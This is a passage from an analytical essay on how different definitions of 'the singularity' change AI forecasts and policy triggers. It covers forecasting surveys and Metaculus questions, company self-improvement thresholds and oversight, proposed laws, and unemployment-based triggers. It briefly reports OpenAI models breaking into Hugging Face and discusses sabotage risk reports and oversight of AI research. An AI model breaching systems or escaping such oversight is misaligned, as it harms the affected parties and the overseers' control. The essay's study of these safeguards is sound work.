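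Chalmers would caution that people who argue about Pluto may also disagree about whether astronomers should choose the most useful terms. That disagreement is real, but it affects the argument about Pluto only through the word "planet". Disagreements about when to act may likewise affect the argument over whether "the singularity has begun" only through the word "singularity", if each side simply wants to use the word for the moment it considers urgent. The original dispute would then be wholly verbal, though related to more important ones. This makes little practical difference, since people who apply the test will still find the questions worth arguing about.

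Even a verbal dispute can have practical consequences. Chalmers cites laws and contracts, where people's rights may depend on what a word covers, and words such as "torture", which change attitudes to whatever they describe. "Singularity" has some of the same effect on attitudes, even when everybody already accepts the facts it describes.

### One definition, several events or a cluster of signs

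If everyone adopted a single definition, people would know what a claim meant and could compare claims made in different years. But nobody has the authority to impose one, and any single choice leaves out something that many people care about. Capability thresholds can miss a case in which people lose influence but remain comfortable, while a definition based on felt disruption misses the sealed laboratory. Seth's standard, which requires both capability and disruption, excludes both test cases.

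A second option is to treat the singularity as a cluster of signs and declare it when enough of them appear. This suits a change that may have no single decisive moment, and it is harder to manipulate than one measure. But someone has to decide which signs to include and how to weight them. In the table, the sealed laboratory meets at least three definitions and the quiet society meets two. A rule that required three would count the laboratory, which affected nobody, and exclude the society, which changed completely. The laboratory meets more definitions only because the table divides capability into four rows. If capability were a single row, the society would meet more.

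The remaining option is to stop using "singularity" in serious claims and name each event separately. A speaker would say that AI leads a quarter of one company's research, or that young people's employment has fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI. Observers could date and check each event, and they would no longer have to decide whether the sealed laboratory or the quiet society is the singularity. However, a list contains only the events its writers thought of, and until recently few lists would have included people losing influence while living comfortably. Separate names also don't show how the events are connected or which one deserves the most attention.

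Naming the events is still the best of the three approaches for settling arguments, because it removes the part of the dispute that is only about words. It would have required Stripe to tell its investors about the rise in incorporations instead of saying that the singularity began on January 1. A cluster of signs is also useful as a list of things to monitor, as long as nobody adds them up to decide whether the singularity has begun.

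## What each definition does to a forecast

Naming the events separately also makes it possible to forecast them, because a forecast can be right or wrong only if people can recognize the event when it happens. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He was wrong if he meant literally infinite progress, but some of the executives who announced the singularity in 2026 would say he was right if he meant only that change would become bewilderingly fast.

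### How people score a forecast

A forecasting question needs a resolution criterion, a written rule that decides whether the event has happened. A good rule describes the event, sets a deadline, and specifies who will provide the evidence and what to do if they stop publishing it. After the deadline, someone applies the rule and scores the forecasts. One common method is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

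The forecaster's probability is p, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. A single score means little, but an average over many questions helps distinguish skill from luck. If people can't agree whether the event happened, they can't calculate a score.

The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich didn't define the term, although he is unusually careful about scoring his own predictions. Benaich judged that two of his ten predictions from the year before were right, five partly right and three wrong. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet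 all of them, but this rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027" because it states no conditions.

A loose definition is not much better. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, which it described as AI helping to create a better version that can continue the process with less human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26% thought it already existed, while 35% thought it would take between 3 and 25 years. The sample is small, but people who disagree this much about the present would disagree about how to resolve a forecast about it.

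### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In 2023 the research project AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues when machines would outperform people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 with one wording of the question and by 2116 with another.

The earlier date is for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The later one is for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both cases, AI Impacts told the researchers to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. It also told them to consider when automation would be feasible, not when it would be adopted, so neither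 date is a forecast of when people will lose their jobs.

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart, but they suggest several reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some people may also have included physical work only when thinking about occupations. Some may have imagined employers actually replacing their workers, although AI Impacts had instructed them not to. In that case, part of the 69-year gap is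 the delay between capability and disruption.

The gap dates back to the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers expected full automation to take 122 years. AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new dates.

| When researchers answered | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap in years |
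|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The latest survey answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Only about 10% of the people it invited replied, and the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it drew from. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022 while the definitions stayed the same, so the trend is easier to trust than any one date.

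The answer format also affects the forecast. In 2023 AI Impacts gave half of the researchers fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50% date 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two formats equally, so a different weighting would change it.

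### Predicting a test or a vote

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two long-running questions about general AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the easier one. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists its four requirements:

- pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person
- score at least 90% on multiple-choice questions that require knowledge of the world
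- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said that AI had met all of these except the old video game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited three models, and Metaculus requires a single system to meet them all. An AI system could do much of a company's research and still not count if nobody had tested it on the game.

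The harder question requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also show broad expertise and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, repeats the Turing test requirement.

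| Metaculus question | Median in October 2025 | Median in October 2026 | Range in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Over the year, the forecast date for general AI came more than two and a half years closer, while the date for weakly general AI came only six weeks closer. The range for the easier question begins before the forecasts in the last column were made, possibly because some forecasters thought a system had already qualified or had not updated their answers.

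Precise tests make a question easier to resolve, but a system might pass them without having what people mean by general intelligence. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves Metaculus' harder question won't deserve to be called AGI. Only seven people traded, so the figure is weak evidence. The market's resolution also depends on whether its creator feels comfortable using the term, which is the kind of subjective judgment Metaculus was trying to avoid.

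The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. It counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the institute's panel agrees that such a system exists. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who are people with very good forecasting records.

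The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. The 2050 date excludes futures in which the panel never agrees, so if 80% is the overall chance, the chance by 2050 is half of that, or 40%. The experts' 75% date was 2065, which corresponds to an overall chance of 60%, so their overall 50% date falls between 2050 and 2065.

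A panel vote can't saturate as a test can, but it requires forecasters to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. A system might meet the definition in 2035 while half of the panel argues for years about its cost. The answers are also easy to misread. The institute once asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23%. It first reported this as a 23% probability, then corrected its report after a critic objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower could still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

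It isn't clear how much of the twenty-year gap between Metaculus's 2030 and the institute's 2050 comes from the wording, because different people answered the two questions and the institute's panel answered about six months earlier. The AI Impacts surveys are better evidence about wording because both versions went to researchers from the same field at the same time. The AI Futures Project expects events to move even faster than Metaculus's forecast. According to the title of the project's November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all".

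Experts on the institute's panel also gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important to society as agriculture. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. The comparison is rough because one figure is a mean and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that a definition based on impact doesn't always give a later date than one based on capability.

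### Where the questions go wrong

A test can become too easy to be useful for further forecasts. Metaculus users expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, to reach 96.5% before 2027, which would leave the test little more to measure. Corrections to published results can also change how a forecasting question resolves. In May 2026, METR found that an early version of Claude Mythos had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A correction METR made in March changed results by up to 20%, and a reduction of that size would lower the Mythos figure to about two and a half hours. A question with a three-hour threshold would then resolve as no instead of yes, unless its author had specified which version of the results to use.

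Some capability thresholds depend on information that only the companies have. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company has to make that choice, so outsiders would have to rely on what its managers said they would do, and the managers may have reasons to exaggerate or say nothing.

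The decisive event may also happen in secret, but Metaculus requires a public announcement and the Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercial product. If a laboratory built a qualifying system in March and announced it in November, Metaculus would record the date as November. These rules make the questions resolvable, but they are a poor basis for warning of what happens inside laboratories.

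Forecasts about capability often resolve soon enough for people to learn from them. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public did so the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic.

Accuracy in predicting AI progress doesn't show whose forecasts about society to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the survey as those who expected it later. It also warns that large improvements on tests may not have large effects on society. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's future depend mostly on people's views of history and technological change, which a year of test results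 is unlikely to settle.

The public can answer questions about experience without access to a laboratory, but the answers are harder to interpret. If a survey in 2040 asks about the past five years, people will compare their lives with 2035, and much of the upheaval may already have happened by then. Comparing with 2026 would avoid this, but some of the adults answering would have been small children that year.

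Wording may have very large effects on the answers to these questions too. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the researchers gave examples of other unlikely events. People probably know more about their own lives than about human extinction, so the effect should be smaller for questions about their lives.

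People may also name the wrong cause, and their answers come late. A rule that requires two high readings a year apart can't be met in the first year, when help might matter most.

### One forecaster, three questions

The invented questions below show how much a forecast can change when only the definition changes. Each has two deadlines, the end of 2030 and the end of 2040.

1. **Self-improvement.** Will at least two of three independent evaluators, chosen in 2026 and given access to a company's records, report that an AI system designed and trained a better successor with no human doing any of the research, and that the successor then did the same?
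2. **Economic growth.** Will world output, adjusted for inflation, grow by at least 20% in each of two consecutive years, according to World Bank figures published within a year of the deadline?
3. **Felt disruption.** In a yearly survey of adults in the same 20 countries, will at least 30% say in two consecutive years that technology has, within the past five years, made them change occupation, changed their income by a third or more, or made them abandon a major plan?

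The first question needs a further rule for what counts as "better", such as a higher score on private tests that the evaluators renew each year. It would also resolve as "no" if the companies refused to give the evaluators access. The third question fixes all four settings that the definition based on felt disruption requires, but its answer still depends on people identifying the cause correctly.

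Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures and counts what has happened in each by the two deadlines.

| What has happened | Futures by 2030 | Futures by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 8 |
| Self-improvement and fast growth only | 0 | 1 |
| Self-improvement and felt disruption only | 4 | 26 |
| Fast growth and felt disruption only | 0 | 1 |
| Self-improvement only | 15 | 25 |
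| Felt disruption only | 5 | 10 |
| None of them | 75 | 29 |

She can now give the probability of "the singularity" under any definition by adding the rows that meet it. For self-improvement by 2040, for example, she adds 8, 1, 26 and 25 to get 60%.

| What she calls the singularity | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 20% | 60% |
| Economic growth | 1% | 10% |
| Felt disruption | 10% | 45% |
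| Self-improvement and felt disruption | 5% | 34% |
| Any of the three | 25% | 71% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

If a journalist asks a forecaster whether the singularity will happen by 2040, she can say that it is likely (71%) or very unlikely (8%), depending on which definition she uses, without changing her mind. She could also appear to disagree with an economist who has the same beliefs but answers 10% because he defines the singularity by growth.

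Conditional probabilities show how she thinks the events are connected. Self-improvement happens by 2040 in 60 of her futures, and people also report disruption in 34 of those, or 57%. Without self-improvement, they report it in 11 of 40, or 28%. The overall probability has to be consistent with both:

P(disruption) = 34/60 × 60% + 11/40 × 40% = 34% + 11% = 45%

If she had given the same conditional probabilities but only a 30% chance of disruption, she would have contradicted herself. Self-improvement is less strongly connected with growth. Growth reaches the threshold by 2040 in 9 of the 60 futures with self-improvement (15%) and in 1 of the 40 without it (2.5%). People report disruption in 9 of the 10 futures with fast growth.

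She can also use an early event to forecast a later one. Suppose self-improvement happens by 2030 in 20 of her 100 futures, and people report disruption by 2040 in 14 of those 20. If self-improvement did happen by 2030, she would raise her forecast for disruption by 2040 from 45% to 70%. If it didn't, she would lower it to 39%, since people report disruption by 2040 in 31 of the other 80.

If self-improvement is the only one of the three to have happened by the end of 2040, her Brier scores for that deadline will be 0.16 for self-improvement, 0.01 for growth and about 0.20 for felt disruption. If she had only said that the singularity was likely, nobody could have scored her forecast.

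Metaculus forecasts for five years after AGI show the same separation. The median forecast for annual growth in world output is 7.4%, with a range from 3.4% to 11.6%. This would be remarkably fast, but well below the 20% threshold. The median forecast for the share of the US population in work is 39.7%, compared with about 60% today. These forecasters therefore expect an enormous change in work without an economic singularity. However, only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the employment question, and a fall in employment would feel much less like an upheaval if people stopped working by choice.

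### Making the questions more useful

Researchers can track changes in opinion better if they keep the wording fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's importance after nine months and compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. On a ten-point scale, the average forecast rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. New wording or a new set of people could easily have caused shifts this large. Where wording matters a lot, researchers can also give two versions to random halves of the sample, as AI Impacts did with years and probabilities.

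Researchers sometimes have to replace a definition, because keeping its wording fixed does not make it a good one. They can then ask the old and new versions together for a few rounds, so that readers can see how much of a change in the forecasts comes from the new wording rather than from a change in opinion.

Independent measurement helps most with capability questions, particularly if the question's author chooses the evaluator before anyone knows the answer. The author should also specify what data a company must provide and what happens if it refuses. Otherwise, the company could keep the answer at "no" by withholding data or change it to "yes" by publishing its own score.

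Asking people about both AI's capabilities and its effects shows which of the two they disagree about. In August 2026 Anthropic and the polling firm Morning Consult put the same questions to Anthropic staff and US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this association was about equally strong. The two groups apparently disagreed mostly about what AI would be able to do, and much less about what would follow.

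In AI Impacts' surveys, forecasts of when machines would be able to do every task also changed more than forecasts of what would happen afterward. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Over the same period, the expected date for those machines moved from 2061 to 2047. A survey that asked only for the date would not have shown that the other forecast stayed the same.

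Conditional forecasts don't show whether one event causes another, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes as a known flaw. The imaginary forecaster expects more disruption by 2040 if self-improvement happens by 2030, but heavy investment in AI might cause both. A government that prevented self-improvement could not assume the chance of disruption would fall to 39%, because the same investment might still transform people's work through AI that never improves itself.

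## What each definition does to policy

A government that writes a bad definition into law may act at the wrong time or never act, whereas forecasters can drop a definition once it has misled them. A policy trigger is a condition, chosen in advance, that puts a duty or measure into effect as soon as it is met. Triggers based on machine capability tend to fire early, with more false alarms, and those based on disruption in ordinary lives tend to fire late.

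### What the companies promise

The most detailed triggers for AI self-improvement are voluntary ones that AI companies wrote for themselves. The table compares the upper thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("Critical") | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much research AI could do | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Work as a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
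| How fast AI improves | At least twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of AI | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI |
| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal "governance function" |
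| What follows | Tighter security, monitoring of all AI development, risk reports with outside review | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or risky internal use |

OpenAI also has a lower threshold, "High", for models that help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires only stronger security at that level.

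Anthropic's threshold of twice the old pace and OpenAI's of five times are further apart than they look, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, AI improves ninefold in a baseline year, through three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient. At twice that pace, two years of progress fit into one, and AI improves 81-fold. By the same arithmetic, a full year at OpenAI's threshold would bring a 59,000-fold improvement. A company progressing at twice its old pace would be at Anthropic's threshold, arguably past Google's and far short of OpenAI's.

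Anthropic requires only that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to speed up further. That helps explain why Cotra thought METR's findings put Anthropic past the threshold, even though AI's own contribution was slightly less than a doubling.

The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's speed threshold would be triggered too late, after about three years' worth of progress. The three-year figure is right if the threshold's "several months" means about seven. If it means three, only 15 months' worth of progress would accumulate. The essay also objects that OpenAI never specified the number of months. OpenAI could act sooner under its other test, the superhuman agent, but that test has the usual problems of a level threshold.

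The essay proposes halting when METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months. Two months is about 350 working hours, but METR's longest tasks take 16 hours, so an evaluator using the current tasks could not tell when a model had reached two months.

### Who decides, and what they have to do

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the company itself concludes that a model crosses the threshold for automated research. The requirement therefore depends on the company's own conclusion, which is the judgement that most needs outside scrutiny. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review at other times and must approve the reviewers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's rules, likewise finds that they rely on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

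The judgement is also getting harder. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed the research threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, a simpler trigger that works even when nobody is sure whether a model has crossed the research threshold.

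OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty over its separate Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. In early August OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" Critical abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra did meet the threshold.

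A rule that applies when a company can't rule out that a model has an ability will take effect earlier than one that requires proof, and will more often apply by mistake. The standard of evidence can therefore matter as much as the threshold. Google addresses this by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that staff examine a model more closely before it reaches a critical level.

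The Astra case also shows that "halt further development" leaves much open. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its own Critical standard. OpenAI described stronger safeguards and went ahead with the release. Whether that was prudent depends on how good the safeguards are, which the threshold does not determine. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the whole framework, so the thresholds may also change.

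Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Google recommends its highest level of security only if the whole field adopts it. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but these conditions mean that competition can prevent the response even when the trigger works perfectly.

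### Proposals for binding rules

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants governments to remove that excuse. In September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. In a sequel published on 30 November, he proposed five principles for legislation, which Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, summarizes:

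- Companies would have to assess the risks before training or deploying powerful models.
- Government-approved testers could block unsafe models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one.
- Companies could not train or deploy more capable models until they met matching safety standards.

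The waiting period is the most direct attempt to regulate recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Like Ord's minimum generation time, it prevents any round of improvement from being shorter than the wait. If a company now takes six months to get from one model to the next, adding 90 days makes the cycle 50% longer. If AI cuts the cycle to one month, the same 90 days makes it four times as long. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and the most effect when it is fast, and nobody has to measure the speed.

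Anthropic plans to test a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On the same assumptions, that would lengthen the six-month cycle by 8% and the one-month cycle by 47%. A company could weaken either version by using the previous model to prepare the next one during the wait. It could also release improvements too small to count as a new model, so the law would need to define "new".

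Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", but Amodei considers a pause or a ban infeasible and undesirable. A ban would also need a definition of "too powerful". Regulators would have to apply it before anyone has built the system, so they would need a trigger based on plans or earlier models.

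OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours of Amodei's. It suggests limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and thresholds that developers may pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. To measure capability, it favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

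Perplexity has serious defects as a measure, despite the convenience of a single number computed during training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Epoch found that reasoning models were improving fastest. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

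The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already contains a binding trigger based on training computation rather than measured capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

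Developers can estimate computation before they start training, so this trigger can apply very early. But computation is a proxy for capability, and the link between them weakens as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given performance halved every year, a developer could match today's threshold model after three years with an eighth of the computation. The trigger would miss that model unless the Commission intervened, but would still catch larger models that were no more dangerous.

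The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could set up all of these without a definition of superintelligence. A definition would matter if a stronger duty, such as stopping work, depended on it. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company backing out of its promises could endanger the public.

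### Triggers in unemployment figures

Mass unemployment could easily cause the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI counts as "severe harm". But OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and a gradual loss of jobs would probably fail that test. Governments would have to respond to it through other rules, some of which have existed for decades.

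The economist Claudia Sahm designed a rule in 2019 to start automatic payments to households in a recession. It is triggered when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low for the previous 12 months. The rule has a good record, but it was triggered in the summer of 2024 without a recession that year. Economists still watch it as an indicator, but no law ties payments to it.

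The United States has a labour force of about 170 million, so a half-point rise in the unemployment rate means about 850,000 more people out of work. The 55,000 layoffs for which employers cited AI in 2025 would have raised the rate by only 0.03 points, even if none of those workers had found another job. A disruption confined to young people in a few occupations could be severe for them and still not come close to triggering the Sahm rule. The unemployment rate also excludes people who have given up looking for work.

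Extended Benefits, a US programme created in 1970, gives unemployed people in a state up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when the state's insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers claiming benefits, is high enough. Under the basic test, the rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years.

Because of that comparison, the trigger can switch off while unemployment stays high. Suppose a state's rate rises from 4% to 5.5% and remains there. In the first year it is 138% of the earlier average, and the state qualifies. A year later the average has risen to 4.75%, so the same 5.5% is only 116% of it, and the extra weeks stop. Congress faced this problem after the 2008 financial crisis and temporarily let states compare with a third earlier year. A permanent loss of work to machines would cause the same problem,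 because the average would rise to match the higher unemployment rate.

Neither rule depends on why people are unemployed. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would make large companies and federal agencies file quarterly reports with the Labor Department on layoffs caused by AI. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first. New York State has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to the mass layoffs they report.

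Officials would learn more from such reports than from unemployment figures, but the reports depend on what employers choose to admit. If the reports triggered a tax on automation, firms would have a strong reason to name another cause.

Proposals for automatic support after displacement by AI face the same difficulty. Their closest precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and longer income support for US workers who had lost jobs to imports. The programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022. Before accepting a group, officials had to find that imports had contributed importantly to the layoffs. A similar test for AI would be harder to apply, because customs records show imports but there is usually no record of a decision not to hire a graduate.

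### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why regulators so often seem to act at the wrong time. When a technology is new, they can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The compute threshold applies earliest. It can bind a developer before the model exists, when nobody knows what the model will do. A threshold for the speed of AI research applies later and rests on better evidence, but by then the company has reorganized its work around AI. Rules triggered by unemployment apply last. They rest on evidence that people have been hurt, but employers may already have closed the departments that used to do the work.

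Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the dilemma. For triggers, this means that an early alarm should set off measures that are easy to undo. A 90-day wait qualifies, since a government can cancel it. This advice is less convincing if the harm itself can't be undone, because an easily reversed measure may then be too weak.

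### When a noisy alarm is worth having

An early trigger can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a severe upheaval is coming. The upheaval would cost $100 billion if the government did nothing, $60 billion if it acted late and $20 billion if it acted early, including the cost of the measures. Acting when no upheaval was coming would waste $10 billion.

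The early trigger misses 20% of real upheavals and gives a false alarm in 30% of the cases where nothing is coming. The late trigger has an error rate of 5% in both cases. The expected cost of using either one is

cost = p[(1 − m)A + mD] + (1 − p)fW

Here p is the chance of an upheaval, m the rate of missed alarms and f the rate of false ones. A is the cost of an upheaval if the government acts, D the cost if it does nothing, and W the waste from a false alarm. In billions of dollars, the results are:

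- **Early:** 0.1 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 6.30
- **Late:** 0.1 × (0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 100) + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 6.65

The early trigger is slightly better, although 77% of its alarms are false. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Early trigger | Late trigger | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.30 | 6.65 | Early |
| Late action reduces the cost to 30 | 6.30 | 3.80 | Late |
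| Late action achieves nothing | 6.30 | 10.45 | Early |
| A false alarm wastes 20 | 9.00 | 7.10 | Late |
| The chance of an upheaval is 5% | 4.65 | 3.58 | Late |

If late action achieves nothing, the late trigger is worse than having no trigger, which would result in a loss of 10. People who fear a permanent loss of control have this situation in mind. Someone who mainly expects job losses can reasonably prefer the late trigger, because benefits still help after a layoff.

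The government can also use both triggers. Suppose the early alarm sets off only preparations, such as inspections and plans for emergency benefits, which cost 1. If an upheaval then comes, late action reduces its cost to 35 with these preparations, instead of 60 without them. If the two triggers' errors are independent, the expected cost falls to 5.10, less than with either trigger alone.

Real governments lack most of these numbers. Economists can test the Sahm rule on many past recessions, but nobody can measure how often a threshold for automated research would falsely signal an intelligence explosion, because none has happened. Anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can also justify almost any early trigger. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumption two people disagree about than for choosing a policy.

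### Who would accept the alarm

A trigger also needs enough public support for a government to act when it is met. Capability triggers are weak in this respect because they depend on experts and on data that companies control. Voters whose lives feel normal would have to accept restrictions on a useful product because of a report with its best evidence removed. Embedded evaluators would help only if the public trusted them and they were free to publish.

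OpenAI concedes part of this when it says that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the company has also proposed common measures of self-improvement, along with oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review. But OpenAI does not intend these standards as a licensing system, and each government would decide whether to give them legal force.

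Defining the singularity by disruption in ordinary lives has the opposite strengths. People know without an expert's help when they have lost work, and they vote. But they may blame the wrong cause. In a recession caused by high interest rates, voters could demand limits on AI that would save few jobs. If AI took the jobs during a boom in trade, they could demand tariffs instead.

### Different triggers for different measures

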